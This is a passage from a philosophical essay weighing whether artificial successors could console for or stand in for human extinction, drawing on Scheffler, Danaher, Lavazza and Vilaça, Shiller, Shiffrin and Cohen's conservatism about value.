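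The entries for AI that shares our values make values and personhood look more independent than they are. On Scheffler's account, valuing involves emotions as well as beliefs, so a machine that talked about *Hamlet* just as an enthusiast does, but felt nothing, would not value the play. It would lack our values as well as personhood, and so be closer to the caregiver robots than to Crocker's aliens. Crocker himself thinks the case of AI depends almost entirely on whether artificial consciousness is possible.

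The same doubt applies to uploads. *P zombie universe another x risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "consensual extinction" in which every human chooses to be uploaded and the resulting digital minds have no moral value. From the outside, everybody might seem to have survived. If uploads have minds, they come closer to human survival than any other artificial successor in the table, because each begins with a particular person's memories and attachments.

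Adding up the marks in each row would be a poor way to choose between successors, because people care about different conditions. The severed humans do well on species, personhood and birth, but a playwright could reasonably prefer an audience of conscious machines. Someone with Bennett's preference would choose the severed humans, and so might the cancer researcher. None of the five fully satisfies all four conditions. Ordinary descendants who grow up in our culture do, which may be why we seldom have to ask which condition we care about.

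### Would people accept AI successors?

Nobody seems to have run a survey or experiment on whether people would see AI successors as a consolation for human extinction, let alone as equivalent to human survival. Scheffler, Bennett and Crocker base their verdicts on intuition.

Existing surveys on extinction do not separate concern for the survival of humans, persons or sharers of our values. In the version of their experiment with a far better future, Schubert and colleagues told participants that if everyone died there would be no more humans "and all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". A participant who judged extinction uniquely bad could have been thinking of the humans, the culture or both. In one of their studies, Coleman and colleagues defined extinction as no human being ever living again, and did not mention successors. Most of their participants also assumed that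 extinction would come through a catastrophe involving great suffering, unlike a gentle handover to AI heirs.

The participants' main reasons for thinking extinction bad still give some indication of whether AI heirs would make it less bad. AI heirs who kept human science and art going might prevent much of the loss of human progress, but they would not lessen the pain of the people who died. They also might not satisfy people who feel a duty to protect future generations, unless those people counted the AIs as a future generation.

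Many people might not count AI heirs as persons. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) discusses a study by Ladak and Caviola in which participants doubted that AIs could be sentient, even when asked to imagine future AIs that closely resembled humans. They may have been unable to picture what meeting such a being would be like, or may have thought that a mind has to arise biologically. The paper warns that answers depend heavily on wording and that views could change quickly once people interact with more humanlike systems. A survey on AI heirs would therefore have to distinguish people who reject any nonhuman successor from people who would welcome a conscious one but don't believe a machine could be conscious.

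Public debate shows that the idea of consolation appeals to some people, but not how many. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who argued that AI could carry life beyond Earth. It also records the suggestion that AI-led missions could send human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, to preserve something of humanity if humans on Earth died out. A capsule alone meets none of the four conditions because it contains nobody, and most of its appeal must come from the hope that someone will open it.

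AI successionists think the right AI would be *better* than us, not just equivalent. But they are a self-selected group. A newsletter copy of Vox's article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that the organizer of a symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" told a dissenting speaker that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

A better test would give people several versions of the infertility scenario: one with no successors, one with severed humans, one with unrelated persons, and one with conscious AIs who had taken up human culture. Participants would rate how bad each future was and say whether they would still want to continue their own work. In her review of Scheffler's 2018 book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves objects that his account largely describes what already matters to us rather than explaining why it should.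 The same objection would apply even to a clear majority for or against AI heirs.

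## Danaher's argument for artificial offspring

John Danaher, an Irish philosopher, has made the fullest case that AI heirs could take the place of human ones and might even be better. He starts from an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which Data, an android whose efforts to be more human are meant to win our sympathy, builds a daughter, Lal. Danaher thinks we should try to be more like Data, because creating artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful.

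### What counts as artificial offspring

Danaher calls a thing artificial if people make it, directly or indirectly, by working raw materials into a form they planned. His phone clearly qualifies, while the cows outside his window are a borderline case, because farmers have bred them for thousands of years but evolution shaped much of what they are. Since the definition includes indirect making, it covers Lal, whose maker was himself a machine, and would cover any later generations that AI heirs built.

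Artificial offspring need not have a childhood or a bond with a parent, although the word "offspring" suggests children. They must perceive the world and act in it much as humans do, and care about similar things. They must also be sturdier than humans, with good protection against disease and infirmity, though they need not be immortal. The model is Data, the android from Star Trek, with his emotion chip installed, since a being without emotions might not be able to share our values.

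Danaher also changes Scheffler's central term, defining the collective afterlife as the continued existence of "human-like beings" after your death, on earth or elsewhere in the universe, in conditions roughly like yours. In an earlier blog post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he said that "human-like beings" was his own addition and assumed that these beings did not have to belong to our species. He argues for that assumption in the later paper.

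### The five steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support whatever gives our lives value and meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely than having biological offspring to secure a collective afterlife that sustains meaning and value.
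5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

Danaher argues that we have a reason to create artificial offspring because the prospect of them can make our own lives more meaningful. He cares what happens to the offspring too, but his argument rests on this benefit to us. He treats meaning as a matter of degree, so he doesn't claim that life without them would be empty, and he doesn't claim that we have an overriding duty to create them, since other obligations might outweigh this reason. He answers the objection that such machines are a long way off by saying that we don't have to live to see them. It is enough that humanity commits itself to the project and will probably succeed.

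Step 4 combines two claims: that artificial offspring could give us a collective afterlife at all, and that they might do it better than biological children. Danaher focuses mostly on the second because he thinks the first follows easily from his definitions. In his reading, Scheffler's argument requires future lives roughly equivalent to ours, and artificial offspring would have such lives.

Scheffler's thought experiments are about the end of human beings, so they support step 1 if "collective afterlife" means that humans live on. But step 4 is about human-like beings. The argument works only if human-like beings would sustain meaning in our lives as humans do, which is the point in dispute.

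### From infertility to shared ways of thinking

Danaher tries to close this gap with the infertility scenario, in which people despair at the end of humanity as a whole, including strangers they have no tie to. He infers that future generations must matter to us because of something everyone, past and future, has in common, rather than because we are their biological parents. He prefers to identify this common feature as what he calls rough phenotypic equivalence, since he finds membership of the human species implausible. In biology, a phenotype is an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes. Later beings would need to think and value much as we do, and be willing to preserve and build on our knowledge, art and traditions.

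The scenario does count against the importance of having descendants of one's own, because a childless woman can dread the infertile world, and her dread can't be about her own family line. But it could still be about the human line. Human bodies, genes, ways of thinking and traditions all end together in that world, so we cannot tell from people's dismay which of these losses they mind.

To find out whether we care about the survival of our species or only about the survival of its culture, we need cases in which the culture survives without the species. Crocker's example of aliens who take up human culture gives Danaher some support. But we might still regret the end of our species, and nothing in the infertility scenario shows that this regret would be a mistake.

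Later in the paper, Danaher also argues that if being manufactured disqualified a being from counting as our offspring, it would also disqualify children born after embryo selection or genetic engineering. He adds that a being's moral status should depend on what it is like now, not on how it came to exist. This is a good reason to treat AI heirs well, but it doesn't settle whether they could stand in for human descendants, because beings with equal moral status can matter to us in different ways. Your neighbor's children have the same moral status as yours, but yours matter more to you. And a child born after embryo selection is still human, so we can't infer much about robots from our attitude to her.

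### Why the artificial route might be better

Danaher accepts that humans could keep having children while also creating artificial offspring. He still thinks creating artificial offspring has advantages, apart from any superior abilities they might have.

One advantage of artificial offspring is that they could leave the earth, which the sun will eventually destroy. Humans are badly suited to long journeys in space. We need air, water, food and a stable climate, we depend on other organisms in ways we don't fully understand, radiation harms us, and we die too soon to travel between stars. Danaher thinks artificial beings could escape most of these limits, a line of thought he takes from the philosopher Dan Weijers. The universe itself may end one day, but Danaher claims only that artificial heirs could last longer than biological ones.

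It is unclear how much this adds to the meaning of anyone's life now. If Kauppinen is right that generations beyond a certain horizon add nothing to the significance of what we do, a cancer researcher gains nothing from having heirs in a billion years. Sturdiness would matter more over the next few centuries, when a pandemic that killed every human might leave machines untouched. But machines have weaknesses too, and Danaher mentions accidents, violent attack and loss of power. They would also need factories to make spare parts, whereas humans lived for most of their history without industry.

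Danaher also argues from uncertainty. Some philosophers think that life loses meaning if everything we do will eventually perish, and others disagree. Since we might be wrong to dismiss the worry, he says we should hedge by favoring heirs who could last indefinitely, as long as we give up little by doing so, and he sees "no apparent cost" in trying.

But we might also be wrong about whether our heirs have to be human. Even someone who is fairly sure that species doesn't matter should take seriously the chance that Bennett's attachment to human descendants is reasonable, which is a reason to keep the human line going. Having both kinds of heir would guard against both mistakes, so hedging gives us a reason to add artificial offspring but not to prefer them to human ones.

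The remaining advantages concern the ethics of having children. Danaher points out that sexual reproduction raises questions of consent, that women carry most of the burden, and that children may inherit painful disorders or have parents who neglect them. He doesn't endorse David Benatar's view that life is so full of suffering that we should not bring anyone into existence, but he thinks we should hedge against its being true. Engineers could build artificial beings who never felt cold or hunger, and who had an internal warning system instead of pain.

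These may be good moral reasons to prefer artificial offspring, but none of them makes a collective afterlife more likely. They also apply only if artificial offspring replace some human births. If people had as many children as before, women would bear the same burdens and the same number of children would inherit disorders.

Danaher also considers whether we could get the same advantages by making humans tougher. He replies that humans who had overcome all these frailties would be so different from us, and so much the product of human skill, that they would amount to artificial offspring. In any case, he thinks building a new being from scratch would be safer, because evolution has fitted the parts of the human body together in ways we only partly understand, so changes can backfire.

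If enhanced humans count as artificial offspring, the argument no longer favors robots in particular. People who care about descent could accept the argument and choose enhanced humans as heirs, since they are descended from us in the usual way. Building new beings from scratch avoids experiments on human bodies, but if those beings can suffer, flaws in early designs could still harm them.

### How much like us the heirs must be

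Danaher wants our heirs to have abilities within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, not to be superintelligent. In a footnote he calls it "very important" to his argument that they are not drastically different from us. If they were, they might no longer care about our projects, and we would have no reason to expect them to continue them.

It may be hard to meet this condition and keep the advantages. Beings who never get hungry, may feel no pain and live for thousands of years are already very different from us, even if they are no cleverer. They would also have a long time to change, especially if they designed their own successors. Human values change too, as Scheffler stresses, but human bodies have changed much less. A modern reader can enjoy a Roman poem about old age without sharing many Roman values, because people still grow old. AI heirs might have no such link to us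 after a few thousand years.

A reviewer raised a related worry with Danaher. According to theories of embodied cognition, our bodies shape how we think and what we value, so beings with very different bodies may not come to share our outlook. Danaher replies that we could give artificial beings bodies that interact with the world much as ours do. He adds that the most important projects, such as seeking knowledge, making art and relieving suffering, have little to do with biology, and that people turn to them only once they have met their basic needs. If the heirs still lack something, they might make up for it by achieving things we cannot.

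Danaher's examples favor his case. A mathematician might not care whether her successors eat, but Altshuler's Cajun cook would. Even art and the relief of suffering depend more on biology than he suggests. Much art is about hunger, sex, illness and death, and heirs who did not suffer could relieve only the suffering of any humans or animals still alive. Danaher also concedes that something might be lost when he claims that new achievements might compensate for it.

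### Running the doomsday scenario again

One objection is that human vulnerability may be essential to what we value. To answer it, Danaher modifies Scheffler's doomsday scenario. Suppose the next generation will consist entirely of artificial beings like Data, who share our general outlook and many of our hopes. Thirty days after you die, a meteor or a global computer virus will destroy them all. He thinks this prospect would distress us about as much as Scheffler's original scenario, and that we can therefore be "equally invested" in artificial heirs.

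Many readers probably would be distressed, but this scenario compares artificial heirs who survive with artificial heirs who don't, and the relevant comparison is between human heirs and artificial ones. Someone who thought AI heirs far inferior to human ones could be just as horrified to lose them, since nobody else would be left, just as Hiller's desert traveler can't do without the oranges once the apples are gone.

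We might be distressed because the meteor would kill a whole population of thinking, feeling beings, rather than out of concern for our own projects. Most of us would be appalled by those deaths even if the beings had never heard of us, much as we might regret the loss of Timmerman's planet. Scheffler moved from doomsday to infertility to set aside horror at people being killed, and Danaher needs to do the same. In a gentler version, the artificial beings would live out their lives in peace but be unable to build successors.

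Using Data as the example also makes it easier to sympathize with artificial heirs. A human actor plays him and human writers wrote his lines, so readers picture someone with a human face and voice. They might react differently to heirs that looked like warehouse machinery.

A fairer test would also include a future in which human generations continue, to see whether people would have any reason to prefer it. Danaher's scenario gives some support to the idea that AI heirs would be a consolation, but none to the idea that they would be as good as human heirs, let alone better.

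### Danger, cost and inequality

Danaher acknowledges that creating artificial offspring could waste money, and that machines smarter than us could threaten our existence. He answers the first objection by saying society already spends a great deal on projects of little moral worth, such as new social media apps, and that moving some of that money to artificial offspring might leave us no worse off. This is a weak defense, because we could move the same money to vaccines. As for the danger, he says we should go slowly and carefully, since we already have biological offspring to rely on.

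The danger matters more than this suggests, because it directly affects step 4. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years, and that AI heirs would carry on in half of the cases where humanity dies out. If we create them, the chance that somebody carries on rises from 80 to 90 percent. But if creating them also lowers humanity's own chance to 60 percent, the chance that somebody carries on is 80 percent, the same as if we had never built them.

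Those figures give human and AI heirs equal weight. Someone who thinks AI heirs are only half as good as human ones would score the safe project at 85, the dangerous one at 70, and no project at all at 80. So people who see AI heirs as a consolation should accept much less risk to humanity than people who see them as equivalent to human heirs.

Humans might treat artificial offspring as products and make servants of them, or the offspring might look down on us. Danaher replies that parents already plan, pay for and partly select children through fertility treatment, and that society does not treat those children as inferior. He also takes hope from the disability rights movement, which has persuaded many people that physical and mental differences do not justify unequal treatment. But disabled people won that recognition from other humans. If artificial offspring became much more powerful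 than us, we would depend on their goodwill, and we have no experience of how such beings would treat us. Danaher accepts that worries about inequality might outweigh his argument.

### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) would create AI heirs only as a last resort. In *Human Extinction and AI*, they argue that conscious, rational beings give the world much of its value, and perhaps all the value in the universe if we are alone in it. If humanity were about to die out, artificial successors could save some of this value. The plan suits slow threats, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses. A sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build successors, so only those already in reserve could take over.

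Lavazza and Vilaça take as their model Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot companion to learn to be her seriously ill daughter. Some successors would likewise imitate a particular person's voice, knowledge, tastes and affections, with memories supplied as stories, images and sounds. Others would combine typical human psychology with selected traits. In a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, they stress that none of this involves uploading anyone's mind. Even a robot that passed for a particular person would be a newly designed AI trained to have human dispositions.

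Lavazza and Vilaça accept that successors who were not conscious would keep only part of the value of human life. But such successors might become caretakers as well as heirs, by restarting life from chemicals or guiding the evolution of simple organisms until beings like us appeared. The new humans would be a little like the children in Kauppinen's Reset Event, except that the caretakers could pass our culture on to them.

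There could not be billions of robots, so somebody would have to decide which people they imitated. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to favor the young, exclude criminals or choose artists with rich inner lives. They doubt that people could agree in time, and suggest leaving the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, perhaps after a democratic vote. But people would still have to choose the algorithm's goals. Lavazza and Vilaça mention sociable and nonviolent traits but also think a society may need some toughness, and a computer can't determine how much.

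Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes the proposal as a kind of insurance policy and worries that it accepts extinction too readily. The effort might do more good if it went into preventing extinction, including extinction caused by AI. A hostile superintelligence might also stop humans from creating successors at all. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that a network of successors might be able to resist it, but Erler points out that if we could build a friendly network that strong, we could presumably use it to save humanity as well.

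Erler also acknowledges that it might be irresponsible to have no plan for failure, since we can't be sure that prevention will work. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that they are not quick to accept extinction, which they regard as the worst case. They see no conflict between using AI to prevent extinction and using it to prepare successors in case prevention fails.

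Humanity could try to prevent its own extinction and also create AI heirs, but the two projects would compete for money and skilled researchers. People might also try less hard to prevent extinction if they thought successors were ready, as some drivers take less care once they have insurance. How serious this is depends on how fully people think AI heirs would make up for the loss of humanity. Anyone who sees them as only a consolation still has every reason to protect humanity.

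If Scheffler is right that present people need confidence that others will carry on what they value, having AI heirs as a backup might also give them a little more of that confidence, even if humanity never dies out. For this modest benefit, AI heirs only have to be better than no heirs, not as good as human ones, so the insurance proposal avoids the main weakness in Danaher's argument.

### Replacing humans for the successors' sake

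Some people want AI to succeed us because they think that would be better in itself, whether or not it advanced our projects. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once we can design artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should let humanity die out so that they can have our resources. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, with artificial beings keeping the last humans company. On the podcast The Trajectory, Daniel Faggella looks for a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence that would deserve to steer the future. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Sigal Samuel, who wrote Vox's report, describing AI successionists as people who see AI as our rightful heir and therefore think it wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values. Torres warns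 that the label leaves out many people who also want posthumans to replace our species, but who want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Danaher, by contrast, would keep human reproduction going, and argues for creating artificial offspring because they would add meaning to human lives. If the new beings had wonderful lives but took no interest in anything humans had cared about, his argument would fail and Shiller's would not.

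## Preserving what we value

Shiller would let humanity die out to make room for beings with better lives. Many people would resist this even if they agreed that the new lives would be better. Conservatism about value offers them a reason. On this view, valuing a thing normally involves wanting that very thing to last, not just wanting something equally good to replace it. A conservative about value would therefore care a great deal whether AI heirs would keep what we care about or only supply substitutes.

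Scheffler sees a close link between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. If a woman says she treasures an old orchard but shrugs when she hears that a builder will clear it, we doubt that she treasured it. She can prune the trees and fight the builder only while she is alive, and Scheffler regards traditions as practices that people devised largely to get around that limit. He also says that we want the things we care about to flourish, which requires more than the bare survival of, say, an orchard kept only as seeds in a freezer.

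### Cohen and the better statue

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a conservative bias toward keeping what has value even when something of greater value could replace it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this bias with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved *David* from a unique material, and could have destroyed it and reused the material for an *Eve* that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. Cohen's view implies that he should have kept *David*, because making the swap would mean caring about the statue's beauty but not about the statue itself.

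Cohen called this kind of value particular value, and thought a thing has it regardless of anyone's relation to it. He distinguished it from personal value, which depends on a thing's relation to someone. For example, a woman may keep her wedding dress, even though she could buy a finer one, because she was married in it. He also thought we should accept some things as given rather than try to shape them.

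The bias can be outweighed. Bader (2013) states the condition as an inequality in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* gets because it already exists. We should make the replacement only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*). Suppose, with made-up numbers, that humanity is worth 100 and its extra weight is 30. An AI civilization worth 120 would not justify replacing us, but one worth 150 would, although Cohen thinks we should still mourn the loss. His conservatism therefore makes replacing humanity harder to justify without forbidding it, and offers little argument against someone who is sure that AI lives would be a thousand times better than ours.

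Bader points out that the replacement would also gain extra weight once it existed. If the AI civilization worth 120 got the same bonus of 30, the world would have lost 130 and gained 150. People would have reason to lament the change beforehand and to be glad of it afterwards. Bader suspects that extra value can't explain why a thing is irreplaceable, and suggests that existing things may instead have a status we must respect.

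Other philosophers have tried to explain Cohen's cases without appealing to the bias he defends. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo carves *Eve* from other material, leaving *David* intact, and immediately sees how to turn *Eve* into something better. Destroying *Eve* seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, apparently because people have admired *David* for centuries and *Eve* has no history. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that even people who care only about outcomes can explain many of the cases if they count historical significance as a source of value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers the psychological explanation that we become attached to things that are part of our lives and that breaking the attachment hurts.

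If history makes *David* worth keeping, AI heirs would have reason to keep it even if no one felt anything for it. On Quigley's account, the reason to favor *David* comes from people's attachment to it, so after the last human died, the heirs would have that reason only if they became attached to *David* themselves.

*David* has to be given up so that *Eve* can exist, and Shiller's proposal has the same form, since humans would be replaced by better beings. Conservatism is a serious obstacle to such plans. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a utilitarian's blog essay, admits that conservatism is one of the few objections to utilitarianism that amount to a clear principle, and that it explains why you shouldn't press a button to exchange your children for slightly better ones. In the infertile world, however, humanity is ending anyway, so getting AI heirs doesn't require giving it up. Without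 heirs, there would soon be no one to mend a roof over the paintings, so a conservative about value has a strong reason to want AI heirs.

### A thing, a kind of thing, and valuing itself

A person who hopes that music will outlive her may want a particular thing to last, such as the manuscript of Bach's *St. Matthew Passion* or the work itself. She may want a kind of thing to last, in this case music, which can survive the loss of any one piece. Or she may want there always to be someone who cares about things and acts for reasons, whatever they care about.

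Some of these hopes could be fulfilled without the others. No successor can carry on your friendship with your oldest friend after you both die, but friendship in general could continue among AI heirs if they were capable of it. Heirs who had no friends might still be devoted to mathematics, so valuing would continue even though friendship had ended.

Seana Shiffrin, one of the commentators in *Death and the Afterlife*, thinks that the end of valuing accounts for much of our dismay at doomsday. *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), a blogger's reading notes on two of the commentaries, summarizes her essay, "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?". Shiffrin largely accepts Scheffler's conjecture but doubts that a simple wish to preserve what we value can explain it. She thinks some valuable things need to end, including our own lives. Values also change over time, and we do not usually despair when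 old ones go, though it can be hard. She finds doomsday dispiriting because valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons", together with the whole practice of valuing and acting on reasons. An asteroid, for example, would end opera even though no one had found something better to do.

Shiffrin then considers a different species succeeding us. She would find this less troubling than doomsday, even with every human gone, if its members were rational, had values of their own, and appreciated what we valued and why. Successors could meet these conditions more easily than they could meet Scheffler's condition of sharing our values. A modern atheist can understand why medieval monks prized silence and prayer without wanting to live as they did, and AI heirs might understand us in the same way. But calling the outcome "less troubling" is a claim about consolation, so Shiffrin's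 verdict is close to Scheffler's view of nonhuman persons.

In another of her cases, we discover that aliens created us very recently and planted false evidence of a long human past. This would be unsettling, but she thinks it would be nowhere near as bad as discovering that we had no future. The case counts against the view that the things in Cohen's examples are valuable mainly because of their history. *David* and every other treasure would turn out to be recent fakes, yet people could go on caring about things and making new ones.

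According to *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (Cholbi, 2015), Scheffler seems to backtrack in his reply on how fundamental conservatism is to our reactions to extinction, and on the nonexperiential and nonconsequentialist aspects of valuing. This does little to weaken his argument, because he infers conservatism from people's reactions to doomsday and does not use it to prove that they would react that way. The afterlife conjecture could be true even if people lost heart for Shiffrin's reasons.

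Cholbi argues that someone with no conservative leanings has at least as much reason to hope that humanity will continue. A person who thinks only experiences matter can still be distressed on behalf of the last generation, who would see their projects fail and the people they love die off. Such a person might welcome AI heirs who kept the last humans company or had good experiences of their own, even if those heirs preserved nothing of ours.

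### Heirs who stop playing Bach

Suppose AI heirs keep every score and recording that humans made. They compose new music all the time and care about it deeply, but they no longer perform ours and almost never play the recordings.

Someone who cares about particular things has lost no objects, and the manuscript of the *Passion* is probably safer than it ever was with us. It is harder to decide whether the *Passion* itself has lasted. It is intact if a musical work is a pattern of notes, but if a work is something to sing and play, the *Passion* has become rather like a language with a complete dictionary and no speakers. Scheffler's remark about flourishing fits the second view, since the *Passion* still exists but isn't flourishing.

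Bach's *St Matthew Passion* fell into neglect after his death, until Felix Mendelssohn conducted it in Berlin in 1829. Nobody now would say that it had been lost in the meantime, because an unperformed work is not lost as long as someone might perform it again. The heirs' archive would make a revival easier than it was for Mendelssohn, but the heirs would also have to be capable of wanting one. If they could no longer hear what anyone had seen in Bach, there would be no prospect of a revival, even though they had the score.

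A person who cares about music as a kind has much more reason to be pleased, because music is thriving. But if each new piece lasted nine months and used pitches no human could hear, she might wonder whether the heirs had continued music or invented another art. Many people also care about something narrower than music. A fiddler may want Cajun fiddling to continue, and new symphonies won't satisfy him, however good they are.

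If valuing is what matters, the heirs easily meet this standard, provided they really value what they compose. A machine that composed the same pieces without caring about any of them would not. On Shiffrin's view, the reason the heirs stopped playing Bach also matters. Perhaps they know the *Passion* thoroughly, understand why it moved people, and gradually became absorbed in other things. Or perhaps an engineer's mistake, centuries earlier, made them indifferent to everything composed before 2100. The archive, the new music and the neglect of Bach would be the same in both cases, but in the second the old music would have fallen out of use for no reason.

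Most people in the infertile world would probably care about music in more than one of these ways. A composer who learned that such heirs were coming might feel that her art had a future. A cellist who had spent forty years teaching the Bach suites would find much less comfort in the news, and her reaction would be reasonable.

### When change is a loss

Human descendants might stop playing Bach too. They will certainly change our values in other ways, so it would be unfair to reject AI heirs merely because their values would also change.

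Shiffrin's essay suggests two signs that a change is a development and not just a loss: people had good reasons for it, and they still appreciate what they left behind. But it is unclear who should judge the reasons. If the heirs judge by their own standards, they will approve almost any change, including the engineer's mistake, because beings who are indifferent to old music see nothing wrong with ignoring it. If we judge by ours, we risk condemning every change we would not make ourselves, as defenders of slavery condemned its abolition.

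One way to resolve this is to ask whether people who held the old values could have followed the change and seen the point of each step. Many people who grew up accepting slavery came to oppose it because abolitionists appealed to their existing beliefs about cruelty and freedom. Nobody could follow the engineer's mistake in this way, since it involved no reasoning. Having human heirs doesn't guarantee that values will develop well either, because many human changes fail the same test. Languages have died because conquerors banned them in schools, and fashions in music often shift for no reason that anyone could defend.

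AI heirs would still pose a special risk, because someone could change their values directly without persuading anybody. They would also make the opposite failure possible, in which values stay fixed when they should change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* explains that people once had to pass information from one generation to the next, which inevitably corrupted some of it. Writing helped, but a text holds far less than a mind. Artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what human minds can, might preserve whole minds, which could go on giving mostly unambiguous judgments about new situations.

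If people in 2026 trained a digital music critic that still decided, ten thousand years later, which new works deserve a hearing, our taste would survive almost perfectly. But the practice that Shiffrin wants to preserve includes changing your mind when you find a good reason to. A critic that could never do so would keep our verdicts but lose the practice that produced them. Someone who cares most about valuing might well prefer the heirs who neglect Bach. Conservatism about value also doesn't require us to keep everything unchanged. For example, the woman who wants her orchard to last will have to plant new trees in it.

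### Progress without humanity

If what matters is valuing, or music, or mathematics, then humans may seem to be only the first beings who happened to carry it on. The starkest form of this view is that progress matters and humanity does not. Reser (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory*, comes close to it in a section called "Von Neumann's Ark", named after Noah's ark and the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how machines could copy themselves. Reser wants AI to survive so that intelligence and progress can continue if humanity does not. But Reser also suggests that the AI could bring humans back by cloning, and elsewhere in the work urges people to keep choosing their own aims and not leave their values to machines. Reser therefore treats the ark as a safeguard and doesn't say that humanity is dispensable.

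*How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Biologists explain the urge to have children as a drive to preserve the species' DNA. The paper redescribes it as a desire to preserve information, which people can also satisfy by writing philosophy. It concludes that AI could go on creating good after humans died out.

Information seems to be the wrong thing to preserve, though. A sealed drive containing every musical score would preserve the information in a lifeless universe, but that would console hardly anyone. We want somebody to use the information, and then it matters who they are and whether they care about it. Progress has a similar problem, because much of it counts as progress only if it benefits someone. A better hearing aid, for example, is an advance only if someone could use it. The view is more plausible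 for mathematics, where a new proof might count as progress whoever found it.

Conservatives about value can reply more directly that humanity is one of the things we value. Parents don't want their daughter to live only so that someone will look after the family photographs. Cohen extended his view to human nature. In a remark quoted by Pugh and colleagues, he said he would not want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, even envy, partly because they belong to the package that makes us "the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". By that standard, Danaher's artificial offspring, who might feel neither hunger nor pain, would lack part of what we cherish. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, likewise argues that attachment to humanity, rather than the chance to contribute to its future, explains why we can reasonably care more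 about its fate than about our own.

One of Bader's puzzles is a problem for this reply. Suppose an existing thing is bound to disappear, and we can choose only which of two new things will replace it. A bias toward what already exists gives us no reason to choose one over the other. Everyone now alive will die, and neither the children of the next century nor its AIs exist yet. To favor the children, a conservative has to say that the existing thing is humanity as a whole, which lasts while its members come and go, as an orchestra can outlast all its original players.

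But an orchestra can change a good deal and remain the same orchestra. Cohen described a man who replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes until much of him is artificial, and called this "a ghastly scenario". Pugh and colleagues aren't sure that it is. They argue that Cohen's conservatism doesn't support a sweeping objection to human enhancement. At most, it limits how we enhance ourselves, and it might even favor enhancements that protect our valuable features. If they are right, humanity could perhaps absorb a lot of technology and still be what we are attached to. Newly designed AIs would be more like a second orchestra that had learned the first one's repertoire.

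For anyone attached to humanity, AI heirs could be a great consolation but not the equivalent of human survival. AI successionists may answer that they have no such attachment. If humanity has only personal value, like the wedding dress, they are not overlooking anything, and they and Cohen love different things. If it has particular value, like *David*, everyone has some reason to keep it, including people who would rather see the *Eve*.

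## Unfinished goals and whether superior successors make our work superfluous

A conservative about value wants existing things to last, but much of what people work for, such as a cure for cancer or a proof of an open conjecture, does not exist yet. AI heirs might be very good at finishing such work, perhaps so good that they wouldn't need our help. That would give people a new reason to doubt that their own efforts were worthwhile.

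### Who has to benefit

Scheffler thinks a project is especially vulnerable to humanity's imminent end if its success may be far off, or if its value comes from benefits to many people over a long time. Cancer research has both features, but he thinks one is enough. A conjecture that may take a century to prove has the first, even if the proof makes no one healthier or richer. A vaccine that passed its last trial yesterday has already succeeded as research, but most of its value lies in the infections it will prevent over the next fifty years.

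AI heirs could achieve successes that lie far in the future just by existing long enough. Lasting benefits are harder to achieve because someone has to be there to receive them. The table sorts a few goals by who would receive their benefits, leaving out works made for an audience.

| Goal | Who has to benefit | What AI heirs could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a conjecture | Nobody in particular, though someone should understand the proof | Finish it |
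| Save a coral reef | The animals that live there | Finish it, if they cared to |
| Make buildings safe in earthquakes | Whoever uses the buildings | Finish it, and benefit if they kept anything breakable indoors |
| Cure cancer | Humans and other animals that get cancer | Find the cure, but have no human patients |
| End racial discrimination | The people who suffer from it | Nothing for those people once they are gone |

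Human extinction would end racial discrimination and human deaths from cancer, but no researcher or campaigner would call that success. They want people to live free of these things, which requires that people exist.

Danaher accepts that finding a cure would mean less if nobody needed it afterwards, but the hardy offspring he wants would have little use for medicine.

Few projects fit entirely in one row. Cancer research also teaches us how cells grow and divide, which AI heirs might want to know for its own sake, and it could help dogs, which get cancer too. A researcher who learned that such heirs were coming could hope that someone would use her findings, though probably not for the purpose that drew her to the work.

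### Unfinished business

Bennett's attachment to humanity's future rested partly on a preference for human descendants. He also thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavors are unfinished. Knutzen tries to develop this remark into an explanation of why extinction would be bad.

Knutzen distinguishes two kinds of value. An activity has perpetuation-value if it would be good for it to continue, and progress-value if it is heading toward a goal worth reaching. He treats art as an example of the first kind. After seeing the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science, by contrast, has a goal we can get closer to, the systematic understanding of nature. Knutzen thinks Scheffler's account mostly concerns perpetuation, and that its core would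 be satisfied even if culture stood still forever.

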